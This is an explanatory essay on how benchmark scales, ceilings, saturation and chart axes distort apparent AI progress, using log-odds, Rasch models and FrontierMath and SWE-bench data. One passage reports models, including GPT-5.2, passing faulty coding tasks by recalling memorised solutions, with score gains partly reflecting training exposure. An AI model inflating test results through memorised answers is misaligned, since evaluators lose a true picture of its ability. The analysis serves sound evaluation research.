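# How Benchmark Scores, Percentiles and Chart Axes Distort the Apparent Speed of AI Progress

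## What a progress curve shows and what it cannot show

A progress curve is a chart of how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform over time. The horizontal axis usually shows each model's release date. The vertical axis shows a result, such as the share of exam questions the model answered correctly, its percentile among human test-takers, or the length of the tasks it can finish. Most results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models. Readers use the curves to judge the pace of progress. They see an upward bend as the start of a takeoff (a period in which AI improves far faster than before), a flattening as a slowdown, and a sudden step as a discontinuity.

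Much can depend on that judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "rapid takeoff" position, which holds that AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Safety policy has begun to use the same idea. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research at the main AI companies. The method is to measure AI progress as a number, establish its baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. Such a threshold is only as good as the number it uses, because the same results can break the trend on one scale but not on another.

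A small example shows how. Imagine five models, released a year apart, that improve at a perfectly constant rate. Their underlying ability, the unobserved quantity that a test score should reflect, rises by 2 units a year, from -4 to +4. Each model takes the same test, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Suppose that an ability of x produces a score of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

| Year | Underlying ability | Score | Gain over the year |
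|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | -2 | 11.9% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 38 points |
| 3 | +2 | 88.1% | 38 points |
| 4 | +4 | 98.2% | 10 points |

Someone who had only the scores would conclude in year 2 that the pace of progress had almost quadrupled, and in year 4 that it had collapsed, even though the pace never changed. Most of the distortions in real progress curves are variations on this steady example.

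Real benchmarks behave in roughly this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same formula to link ability to score, with a difficulty and a slope added for each benchmark, and notes that scores generally follow a rough S-shape over time. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, for example, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, the best result when the exam came out in 2020, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by scores of 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. These scores alone don't show whether ability grew more slowly after 2023 or scores were just nearing the exam's ceiling.

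*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) comes closer to the steady example, using thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. It fits an S-curve that shifts at a constant rate with the model's release date, and finds no statistically significant change in the curve's slope. Its preferred measure of speed, however, is the change in success rate. Under a constant shift, that change is largest for tasks that models complete about half the time and shrinks as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

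### Order, intervals and ratios

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on its type of scale. The standard classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 may not match the step from 8 to 9, and any other numbers that kept the order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero. Those two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the warmer object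 is about 10% hotter.

Stevens's practical test was to transform a scale's values and see whether the scale still serves its purpose. If squaring or cubing the values does no harm, the scale is not even an interval scale.

If a benchmark score is read as a count of correct answers, 20% is twice 10%. That comparison is harder to justify when the score stands for something else, such as skill at mathematics. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what being capable means. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, gives the example of two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. Nobody would infer that the first is 50% better at maths. The post argues that much of the discussion of AI progress relies on this kind of inference, and it expresses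 doubt that any good scale of AI capability exists.

Different claims ask for different things from the vertical axis:

| Claim | What the scale needs |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Order |
| Models first passed a given level in March | Order |
| One developer is six months behind another | Order |
| This release was a bigger leap than the last | Equal intervals |
| Progress is accelerating, or slowing down | Equal intervals |
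| AI is halfway from one level to another | Equal intervals |
| Capability doubled, or grows 50% a year | Equal intervals and a true zero |

Unlike other claims about pace, the claim that progress has completely halted does not depend on the scale. If ability stops rising, it stops on every scale, although scores can also stop rising because the test has no harder questions. A partial slowdown can appear on one scale and not on another. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models base language models and reasoning as separate technologies, and predicts that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop. A dispute over whether progress is exponential or levelling off only makes sense on a stated scale.

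A claim of "years of progress in months" depends on a forecast of when the old pace would have reached the new level, so the choice of axis can distort it even though its unit is time. In the steady example, the score has just risen by 10 points at year 1. Extending that gain in a straight line puts the 50% mark about 3.8 years away, but the next model reaches it in one. That counts as nearly four years of progress on the score axis and one year on the ability axis.

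### Why the true scale is hard to find

Temperature measurement had this problem too. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, compares thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When a mercury thermometer reads 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 degrees, one filled with alcohol reads 0, 22, 44, 70 and 100, and one filled with water reads 0, 5, 26, 57 and 100. To someone with only the water thermometer, steady warming would seem to accelerate, with steps of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees.

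Experimenters could not directly check which liquid was right, because measuring how a liquid's volume depends on temperature requires already knowing the temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach went further and held that there is no fact about which temperature intervals are equal until people choose a standard thermometer. Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Ideal-gas theory eventually gave a stronger reason to trust gases, because it relates a gas's behaviour linearly to absolute temperature, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains.

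*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) suggests building scales from familiar reference points, as temperature scales do with the freezing and boiling points of water, and then working out which operations on those scales make sense. The second step is harder, because AI measurement has reference points but lacks the theory, and statistical models alone do not supply it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an objection from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, that any order-preserving transformation of the abilities in a fitted model produces an equally valid model.

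In the steady example, we can replace x with a new measure of ability, y = e^x, and replace the scoring formula with p = y / (1 + y). Every score stays the same, but ability now runs 0.02, 0.14, 1, 7.4 and 54.6, multiplying by 7.4 each year. The same test results fit constant progress and exponential progress equally well. Progress in the example is steady only because we described it that way, and no number of scores from that test could prove that it was steady.

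### How the test bends the curve

A little calculus separates what comes from the models and what comes from the test. Write the score as s = f(x), where f is the curve that turns ability into a score. Ability x changes over time, so the score changes at the rate

s' = f'(x) x'

and the bend in the score curve is

s'' = f''(x) (x')² + f'(x) x''

Here x' is the pace of progress in ability and x'' is its acceleration. The term f'(x) x'' reflects any real acceleration. The term f''(x) (x')² comes from the curvature of f, the function that turns ability into a test score, and it can be nonzero even when x'' is zero. It vanishes everywhere only if f is a straight line, meaning the score is already an interval scale of ability.

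For the S-curve in the steady example, f' = p(1 - p) and f'' = p(1 - p)(1 - 2p). With x' = 2 and x'' = 0, the bend is +32 points per year per year at a score of 11.9%, zero at 50%, and -32 at 88.1%, and all of it comes from the test.

The same term can hide a real acceleration. On this test the score curve bends upward only when

x'' > (2p - 1)(x')²

At a score of 88.1%, with ability rising by 2 units a year, the score curve bends upward only if x'' exceeds about 3 units per year per year. If x'' is positive but smaller than that, the curve flattens even though progress is speeding up. At 11.9%, with ability rising at the same rate, the curve can still bend upward while ability decelerates by almost 3 units per year per year. If the pace doubles in the final year, so that ability goes from +2 to +6 instead of +4, the last score is 99.8% instead of 98.2%, a difference of 1.6 points that is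 easy to mistake for noise.

If ability rises continuously and f is continuous, the score is continuous too, but a steep f can compress its rise into a short time. On the test above, a year's progress from -1 to +1 lifts the score from 27% to 73%. On a test five times as steep, the same progress lifts it from 0.7% to 99.3%. The score still passes through every value in between, but if developers release models only at the start and end of that year, the chart shows two points with a large jump between them. A scoring rule with a threshold, such as giving credit only for a perfect answer, can also produce a jump. A real jump in ability, meanwhile, can be almost invisible on the chart. On the original test, going straight from +4 to +8 adds less than 2 percentage points.

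The continuity of a progress curve is only weak reassurance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that gradual takeoff, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes it, still involves dramatic acceleration. Real curves also plot separate releases, so there is a gap between each point and the next. Calling one of those gaps a jump means that it is larger than the earlier trend predicts, and comparing the sizes of gaps requires an interval scale.

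### What survives rescaling

Some quantities come through any change of scale that keeps the order. If g is such a rescaling, then:

- Rankings stay the same. If A's ability is above B's, g(A) is above g(B).
- The date on which models pass a fixed level stays the same, as long as the level gets relabelled too. Ability first exceeds L on the day that g(ability) first exceeds g(L).
- The time by which one developer leads another at a given level stays the same, since it is the difference between two such dates.

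The lead in time is often the most useful of these. Suppose a second developer follows the steady example exactly one year behind. In years 1 to 4, the gap in scores is 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. A newspaper could report that the leader pulled away and the rival then caught up, even though the rival was one year behind at every level.

Order also permits a limited comparison of speed. If one developer took twelve months to get from 30% to 60% on a test and another took six, the second improved twice as fast on average over that range, whatever the scale, because both started and ended at the same scores. Comparing a rise from 30% to 60% with one from 60% to 90% does depend on the scale. Counting places in a ranking doesn't solve this problem, as the Effective Altruism Forum post shows with a hypothetical example. A company that holds back one very strong model and releases it whole adds a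 single new top place, but releasing the same improvement as 100 small upgrades looks like an unprecedented burst of progress.

Forecasts of takeoff often contain both claims that depend on the choice of index and claims that don't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI capability on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in all fields. At full speed, the index reaches one half after about 15 months and 1 about 3 months later. A different index would put the halfway point elsewhere, but the total would still be about 18 months. The paper's index does have some meaning, because the model assumes that equal steps on it multiply research productivity by equal factors. Saying that the second half takes 3 months is therefore a claim about research productivity, and its value depends on that assumption.

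School test data show how much the choice of scale can matter. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied how the gap in reading scores between Black and white American pupils changes from kindergarten to third grade. Some order-preserving rescalings showed no growth in the gap, while others showed twice the growth found on the published scale. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, found that changes in gaps were much more sensitive to the choice of scale than gaps at a single date. Reversing one reading gap between Black and white students required the true scale to differ from the published one by at least 2 standard deviations at some point on the scale. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations could be enough to reverse one change over time in the reading gap between richer and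 poorer students. Claims about the speed of AI progress are about change, and claims about acceleration are about changes in that speed, so both are probably highly sensitive to the choice of scale.

Nielsen accepts that scores can tell us something beyond their order. If three students score 1000, 1500 and 1510 on the SAT, it is plausible that the middle student really is closer to the top one, even if the exact ratio of the gaps means little. The same seems true of AI scores. A difference that holds up under every plausible rescaling is good evidence, and it is useful to find out which differences do.

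A progress curve still depends on the choice of test. Suppose model A solves 90% of coding tasks and 40% of maths problems, while model B solves 60% and 80%. A benchmark that is three-quarters coding puts A ahead, 77.5% to 65%. One that is three-quarters maths puts B ahead, 75% to 52.5%. Unlike rescaling the scores, changing the mix of questions can reverse the ranking, and with it the dates when models reach a given score and the lead of one over another. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the basis for even ranking AI systems on such attributes can be weak. Dates are also comparable over time only if a given score keeps the same meaning, and new questions or looser rules can change that meaning.

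### The order of the checks

Bond and Lang list three ways to respond when a scale shows only the order of scores: keep to conclusions that hold on every scale, assume something about the underlying quantity, or tie the scores to an outcome that people care about. Checking a progress curve uses all three. It makes sense to account for the shape of f before looking for x'', because the test itself may otherwise produce the apparent acceleration.

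1. Find the lowest and highest scores the test can give in practice.
2. Convert scores between those limits to log-odds, which have no upper or lower bound.
3. Check whether an all-or-nothing scoring rule made the jump.
4. If the axis shows human percentiles, undo the distortion that comes from crowding in the middle of the human range.
5. Where one test covers too little of the range, put several on a common scale, and keep track of the assumptions that hold it together.
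6. Choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis according to the claim.
7. Look at the release dates, in case a jump is only a long gap between measurements.
8. Then test whether a change of pace is larger than noise and whether it survives other reasonable scales.

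## Find the floor and the ceiling of the test

In the steady example, scores could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Most real tests have a narrower range. Guessing keeps scores on multiple-choice tests well above zero, and errors in the answer key or unsolvable tasks can keep even a perfect model below 100%. We need to know both limits to tell how much of a test a model has mastered.

### The floor

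On a multiple-choice test with k options, random guessing earns 1/k of the marks on average, so four options give a floor of 25%. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question. PhD-level experts score 65% on it and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 53% and 12%, so the non-experts do less than a quarter as well as the experts, rather than about half as well as the raw scores suggest.

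Some models can score below the guessing rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's version of *GPQA*, models must reply with only a letter in a fixed format. A model that doesn't follow the format may lose marks for correct answers, and a later model can gain points just by following instructions better.

Tests with open answers have a floor close to zero. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets 1 point or 0 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). But a test with a low floor can still fail to show years of progress. Suppose the five models from the steady example take a test that is 4 units harder, so a model needs an ability of +4 to solve half of it.

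| Year | Underlying ability | Score with open answers | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -4 | 0.03% | 25.0% |
| 1 | -2 | 0.2% | 25.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| 3 | +2 | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| 4 | +4 | 50.0% | 62.5% |

If the open-answer test has 300 questions, the models of years 0 and 1 solve less than one question on average, and the model of year 2 solves about five. The score then rises by 38 points in the final year. On a four-option test of 200 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 3 points, so the first three models look identical. Such a chart shows when models came within the test's range, but not how fast they were improving before that.

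### The ceiling

The ceiling is harder to find, because someone has to check the questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, most of them bug fixes, and automated tests check whether a model's fix works. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) started with the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 faulty. At that rate, the faulty tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved brought the total to 10%. Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark is faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%.

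OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later, less favourable audit. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

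The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. Auditing only a selection matters little for finding the ceiling, because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, which shows that they are passable.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated check of 998 of them confirmed errors in 23.8%, but the paper warns that this is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole. Estimating that rate also requires checking a sample of unflagged questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that 81% of flagged questions had a wrong or subjective answer key, against 3% of unflagged ones. If a test had a tenth of its questions flagged, its overall rate would be 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 3%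 = 10.8%, and a quarter of the bad questions would be unflagged. Land also traces some errors to older datasets, so mistakes in those datasets can lower the ceiling of a new benchmark.

Estimates of a benchmark's error rate can change a lot after a closer audit. Early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, according to Digital Applied (2026), but an AI-assisted audit later found errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A chart that joined old scores to new ones would therefore show a jump even if no model had improved. Scores also rose in 2024 when OpenAI filtered the original SWE-bench to make SWE-bench Verified. The best open-source setup for running GPT-4o went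 from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one.

### Correcting a score

Let g be the guessing rate and c the ceiling. A model that has mastered none of the answerable questions scores about g, and one that has mastered all of them scores c. The share that a model with score p has mastered is then approximately

p' = max(0, (p - g) / (c - g))

The maximum prevents an unlucky guesser from getting a negative result.

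If a model scores 90% on a four-option test with a ceiling of 92%, and guessing would score 25%, its corrected score is (0.90 - 0.25) / (0.92 - 0.25), or 97%. The model has little room left to improve on this test, because 8 of its 10 points of apparent error come from the test itself. If an earlier model scored 80%, the visible error rate has halved from 20% to 10%, but the avoidable errors have fallen from 12 points to 2.

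The correction for guessing matters more at the bottom of the range. On MMLU, which also has four options, GPT-2's 32.4% and GPT-3's 43.9% become 10% and 25% if we leave the ceiling at 100%. GPT-3's score is about a third higher than GPT-2's before the correction and two and a half times as high after it. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and some of that luck will count as mastery in the corrected score.

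A corrected score above 1 usually means that the assumed ceiling is too low. This happens on three well-known benchmarks if we treat every faulty question as unsolvable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, while human engineers found 34.1% broken. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, may be invalid.

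| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Ceiling if all are unsolvable | A high recent score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 84% | 93.9% | 1.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | 70% | 80.3% | 1.15 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 8% | 92% | 96.3% | 1.06 |

A model can pass a faulty task if it remembers the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Other tasks are faulty because their tests are weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. Without those tasks, the ceiling would be about 75%, still below the best score. On a multiple-choice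 exam, a model can also guess the expected answer to a muddled question or ignore an obvious typo.

So the share of faulty questions gives only a rough lower limit for the ceiling, and calculating p' for a range of ceilings is safer. In the example above, the model at 90% has mastered 97% of the test if the ceiling is 92%, but only 87% if the ceiling is 100%.

### How a ceiling hides an acceleration

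In section 1, doubling the steady example's pace in its final year raised the score by only 1.6 points. Doubling the pace in a fifth year instead would have almost no effect on the score. Ability would rise from +4 to +6 at the usual pace, for a score of 99.75%, or to +8 at double the pace, for a score of 99.97%. The difference is about one question in 500. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, that is less than half a question, and one error in the answer key could cancel it out.

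If faulty questions lower the ceiling to 92%, the two scores become 91.8% and 92.0%. Correcting for the ceiling scales them back up to 99.75% and 99.97%, but it also scales up the noise by the same factor, so the acceleration is no easier to see.

### When a test stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top scores are bunched together well below that level, the paper calls the test stagnated. The definition of saturation leaves out human performance because models that have passed the human level may still differ measurably from each other.

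The paper's saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap. For a test with n questions,

SE = √[ (s₁(1 - s₁) + s₅(1 - s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ - s₅) / SE

index = e^(-R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The ordinary formula for the standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results.

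The choice between √n and n has a large effect on the index. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, using √n gives a standard error of 7.8 points and an index of 0.86, which the paper classes as high saturation. Using n gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an index of 0.05, which it classes as low. In the paper's check, switching from √n to n left the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

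With the default settings, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study showed high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. Because the categories shift so much, the ranking of benchmarks is probably more reliable than the number in each category.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors. Older tests tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, which follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Several design choices that people expect to help had no reliable effect:

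- Keeping the test questions private. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so, which makes this weak evidence.
- Asking for open answers instead of multiple choice.
- Writing questions individually instead of from templates.
- Covering several languages. Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were also about 16 months younger on average.

Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate, but this effect is hard to separate from the age of the tests. Private questions may be worth having even if they don't delay saturation, because they make it less likely that a high score comes from memorized answers.

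GPQA Diamond is an example of a saturated benchmark. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it, and the top three scores on its leaderboard are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of about one and a half questions. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 94.1% when Artificial Analysis tested it, according to LabIndex. The difference between that model's two scores is larger than the gap between first and third place at Vals AI.

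Errors in the questions can even change how models rank, which we treated in section 1 as the most robust thing a score can show. Up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, were flawed. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised those questions.

A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate weaker ones. Because its tests had to link older and newer models on one capability scale, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) excluded those on which recent models' scores had a standard deviation below 10 points. The scale uses GPQA Diamond as its reference test and covers hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier.

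### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau can mean that scores have stopped rising, that the models' ability has stopped rising, or that the test can't distinguish between models. Any of these can happen without the others.

In the fifth year of the steady example, the score is nearly flat while ability keeps rising at the same rate. A score can also climb without any matching gain in skill. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training.

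How well a test separates models depends heavily on the number of questions. On a 50-question test, scores of 50% and 60% are only about one standard error apart, even though neither is near the floor or ceiling. With 100,000 reliable questions, 99.0% and 99.2% are almost five standard errors apart. Scores on the larger test would form a flat curve but still rank the models correctly.

If ability has really stopped improving, scores should level off on several tests that still have plenty of solvable questions left. Even then, the halt may be temporary. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI V1, where models' scores clustered below the ceiling until a breakthrough.

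Scores on SWE-bench Verified flattened in early 2026, before they had reached the test's ceiling. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the tasks the audit found faulty suggested a ceiling near 84%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. About two months after its release, the company's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. The two scores don't show how much of the 13-point gain came from better programming and how much from memorization.

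### Measuring models after saturation

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder test, but evaluators can also look at how models reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of solved tasks, including the model's reasoning and tool use, still carry information about ability once every model gets the tasks right.

The experiment recreated saturation from past results. For each half-year, the researchers called a question saturated if the three strongest models from the preceding half-year all got it right. They gave several prediction methods only the correct transcripts from those questions. The methods had to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. The researchers estimated that ability with an item response model, a statistical model that explains results by the gap between an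 AI model's ability and a question's difficulty.

The best method asked a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length gave 0.86. The 5.3-fold improvement over the baseline overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming that progress has stopped. A forecast that extended the existing trend would have been harder to beat.

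Pairwise judging had the lowest error in all four subject areas, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. It also relied on seeing the models' reasoning, which companies usually hide for their closed models. Without the reasoning, its error in coding rose from 0.18 to 0.62. It still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding with their reasoning hidden.

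In early 2025, the first reasoning models brought a sharp rise in mathematical ability, but the pairwise judges underestimated those models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. The judges' mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other new models. This was the worst failure for anyone looking for an acceleration, because a progress curve based on these estimates would have hidden much of the increase.

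## Convert bounded scores to log-odds

Correcting a score for guessing and faulty questions still leaves it between 0% and 100%, so equal gains in ability keep producing unequal gains in score. Log-odds remove both limits. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit p = ln(p / (1 - p))

A model that scores 80% gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4 and its log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. A score of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and a score of 20% gives -1.39.

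Moving up by 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each one unit, although they span 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Near the top, log-odds depend mostly on the error rate. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.7 units, as much as going from 1% to 2%.

In log-odds, the steady example becomes a straight line. So does the section 2 version with a test 4 units harder, where almost all the progress seemed to happen in the final year.

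| Year | Score on the original test | Log-odds | Score on the harder test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | -4 | 0.03% | -8 |
| 1 | 11.9% | -2 | 0.2% | -6 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 1.8% | -4 |
| 3 | 88.1% | +2 | 11.9% | -2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | +4 | 50.0% | 0 |

Both lines rise by 2 units a year. The second is 4 units lower because the test is 4 units harder.

### The Rasch model

The table follows the simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

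logit p = ability - difficulty

Here p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. If the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, p is 73%. Every question has the same slope, so questions differ only in difficulty.

If model A's ability is 2 units above model B's, A's odds of success are 7.4 times B's on every question. The difference between two models therefore doesn't depend on which questions we use to compare them. This is the main argument for treating log-odds as an interval scale, but it holds only as far as the Rasch model fits. As section 1 showed, we can't rule out a rescaled measure of ability from the scores alone, and other link functions would space the same scores differently.

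The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the predictions, so it makes no sense to say that a model with log-odds of 4 is twice as capable as one with log-odds of 2.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the benchmark's set of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released the tier on 11 July 2025, according to henry's (2026) QbitAI article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. In log-odds, the score rose about 6.6 units, from -2.9 to +3.7.

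The test changed between those two dates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an original set of 50 problems, with two public and 48 used for scoring. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that the best model in July 2025 was o4-mini with 6.3%. That score corresponds to 3 of the 48 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. That left 43, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. With these exact counts, the rise is 6.4 log-odds units.

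A single problem changes the last figure considerably. If Astra had solved 39 problems, its score would have been 95.1% and its log-odds 3.0 instead of 3.7. If it had solved all 41, its log-odds would have been infinite. In the middle of the range, going from 20 problems to 21 adds only 0.1. Rounding also matters this close to the ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%, which converts to 3.9 instead of 3.7.

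We can estimate the revision's own effect from GPT-5 Pro, which was tested on both versions. It solved 6 of the 48 original problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and 8 of the 41 revised ones (19.5%), according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch AI's data. Its log-odds therefore rose from -1.9 to -1.4. Epoch AI also raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold in November 2025 and regraded some answers in January 2026, so some of that half unit may come from those changes. Subtracting the half unit leaves a rise of about 5.9 units, though a correction based on a single model is rough.

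| Model | Date | Problems solved | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | -2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | -1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 19 of 48 | 39.6% | -0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | +3.7 |

This curve still steepens after conversion to log-odds. From July 2025 to April 2026, the best score rose by about 0.24 units a month. From then until Epoch AI's run of Astra at the end of August, it rose by about 1 unit a month, or 0.85 after subtracting the half unit for the revision. If Astra had solved one fewer problem, the later rate would still be almost 0.7. So the apparent acceleration is not just a product of the S-curve, although there are only four data points, and LLM Reference lists no test settings for the April score.

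A model's log-odds on one test also can't be inferred from its log-odds on another. henry reports that Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set that asks for computer-checkable proofs of open problems, which gives it a log-odds score of -3.5. If both results reflected a single ability, the Rasch model would put the new set about 7 units above Tier 4 in difficulty. A chart that tracked the best model across both tests without adjusting for that difference would show a sharp drop.

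### Noise and infinite values at the edges

If each of n questions is an independent trial with success chance p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 - p)/n). Near p, a small change in the score changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 - p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

SE(logit p) ≈ 1 / √(n p (1 - p))

With 41 questions, the standard error in log-odds is 0.3 at a score of 50%, 0.5 at 90% and 1.0 at 97.6%. It grows as scores approach 0% or 100%, even though the standard error in percentage points shrinks. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 2% ± 2 points on the original Tier 4 and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 19% ± 6 points. Grok 4's standard error is a third of Gemini 3 Pro's in percentage points, but in log-odds it is 1.0, against 0.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

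The formula also gives the same error in both directions, which is misleading near a limit. For 40 correct answers out of 41, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from 87.1% to 99.94%, or from 1.9 to 7.4 in log-odds. It extends about twice as far above the estimate of 3.7 as below it.

A trend line should therefore give less weight to points near 0% or 100%. The usual weight is n p (1 - p), which is 11.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro's result and 1.0 for Astra's. An unweighted line would give the two equal weight, and Astra's result, as the last point, would strongly affect the slope.

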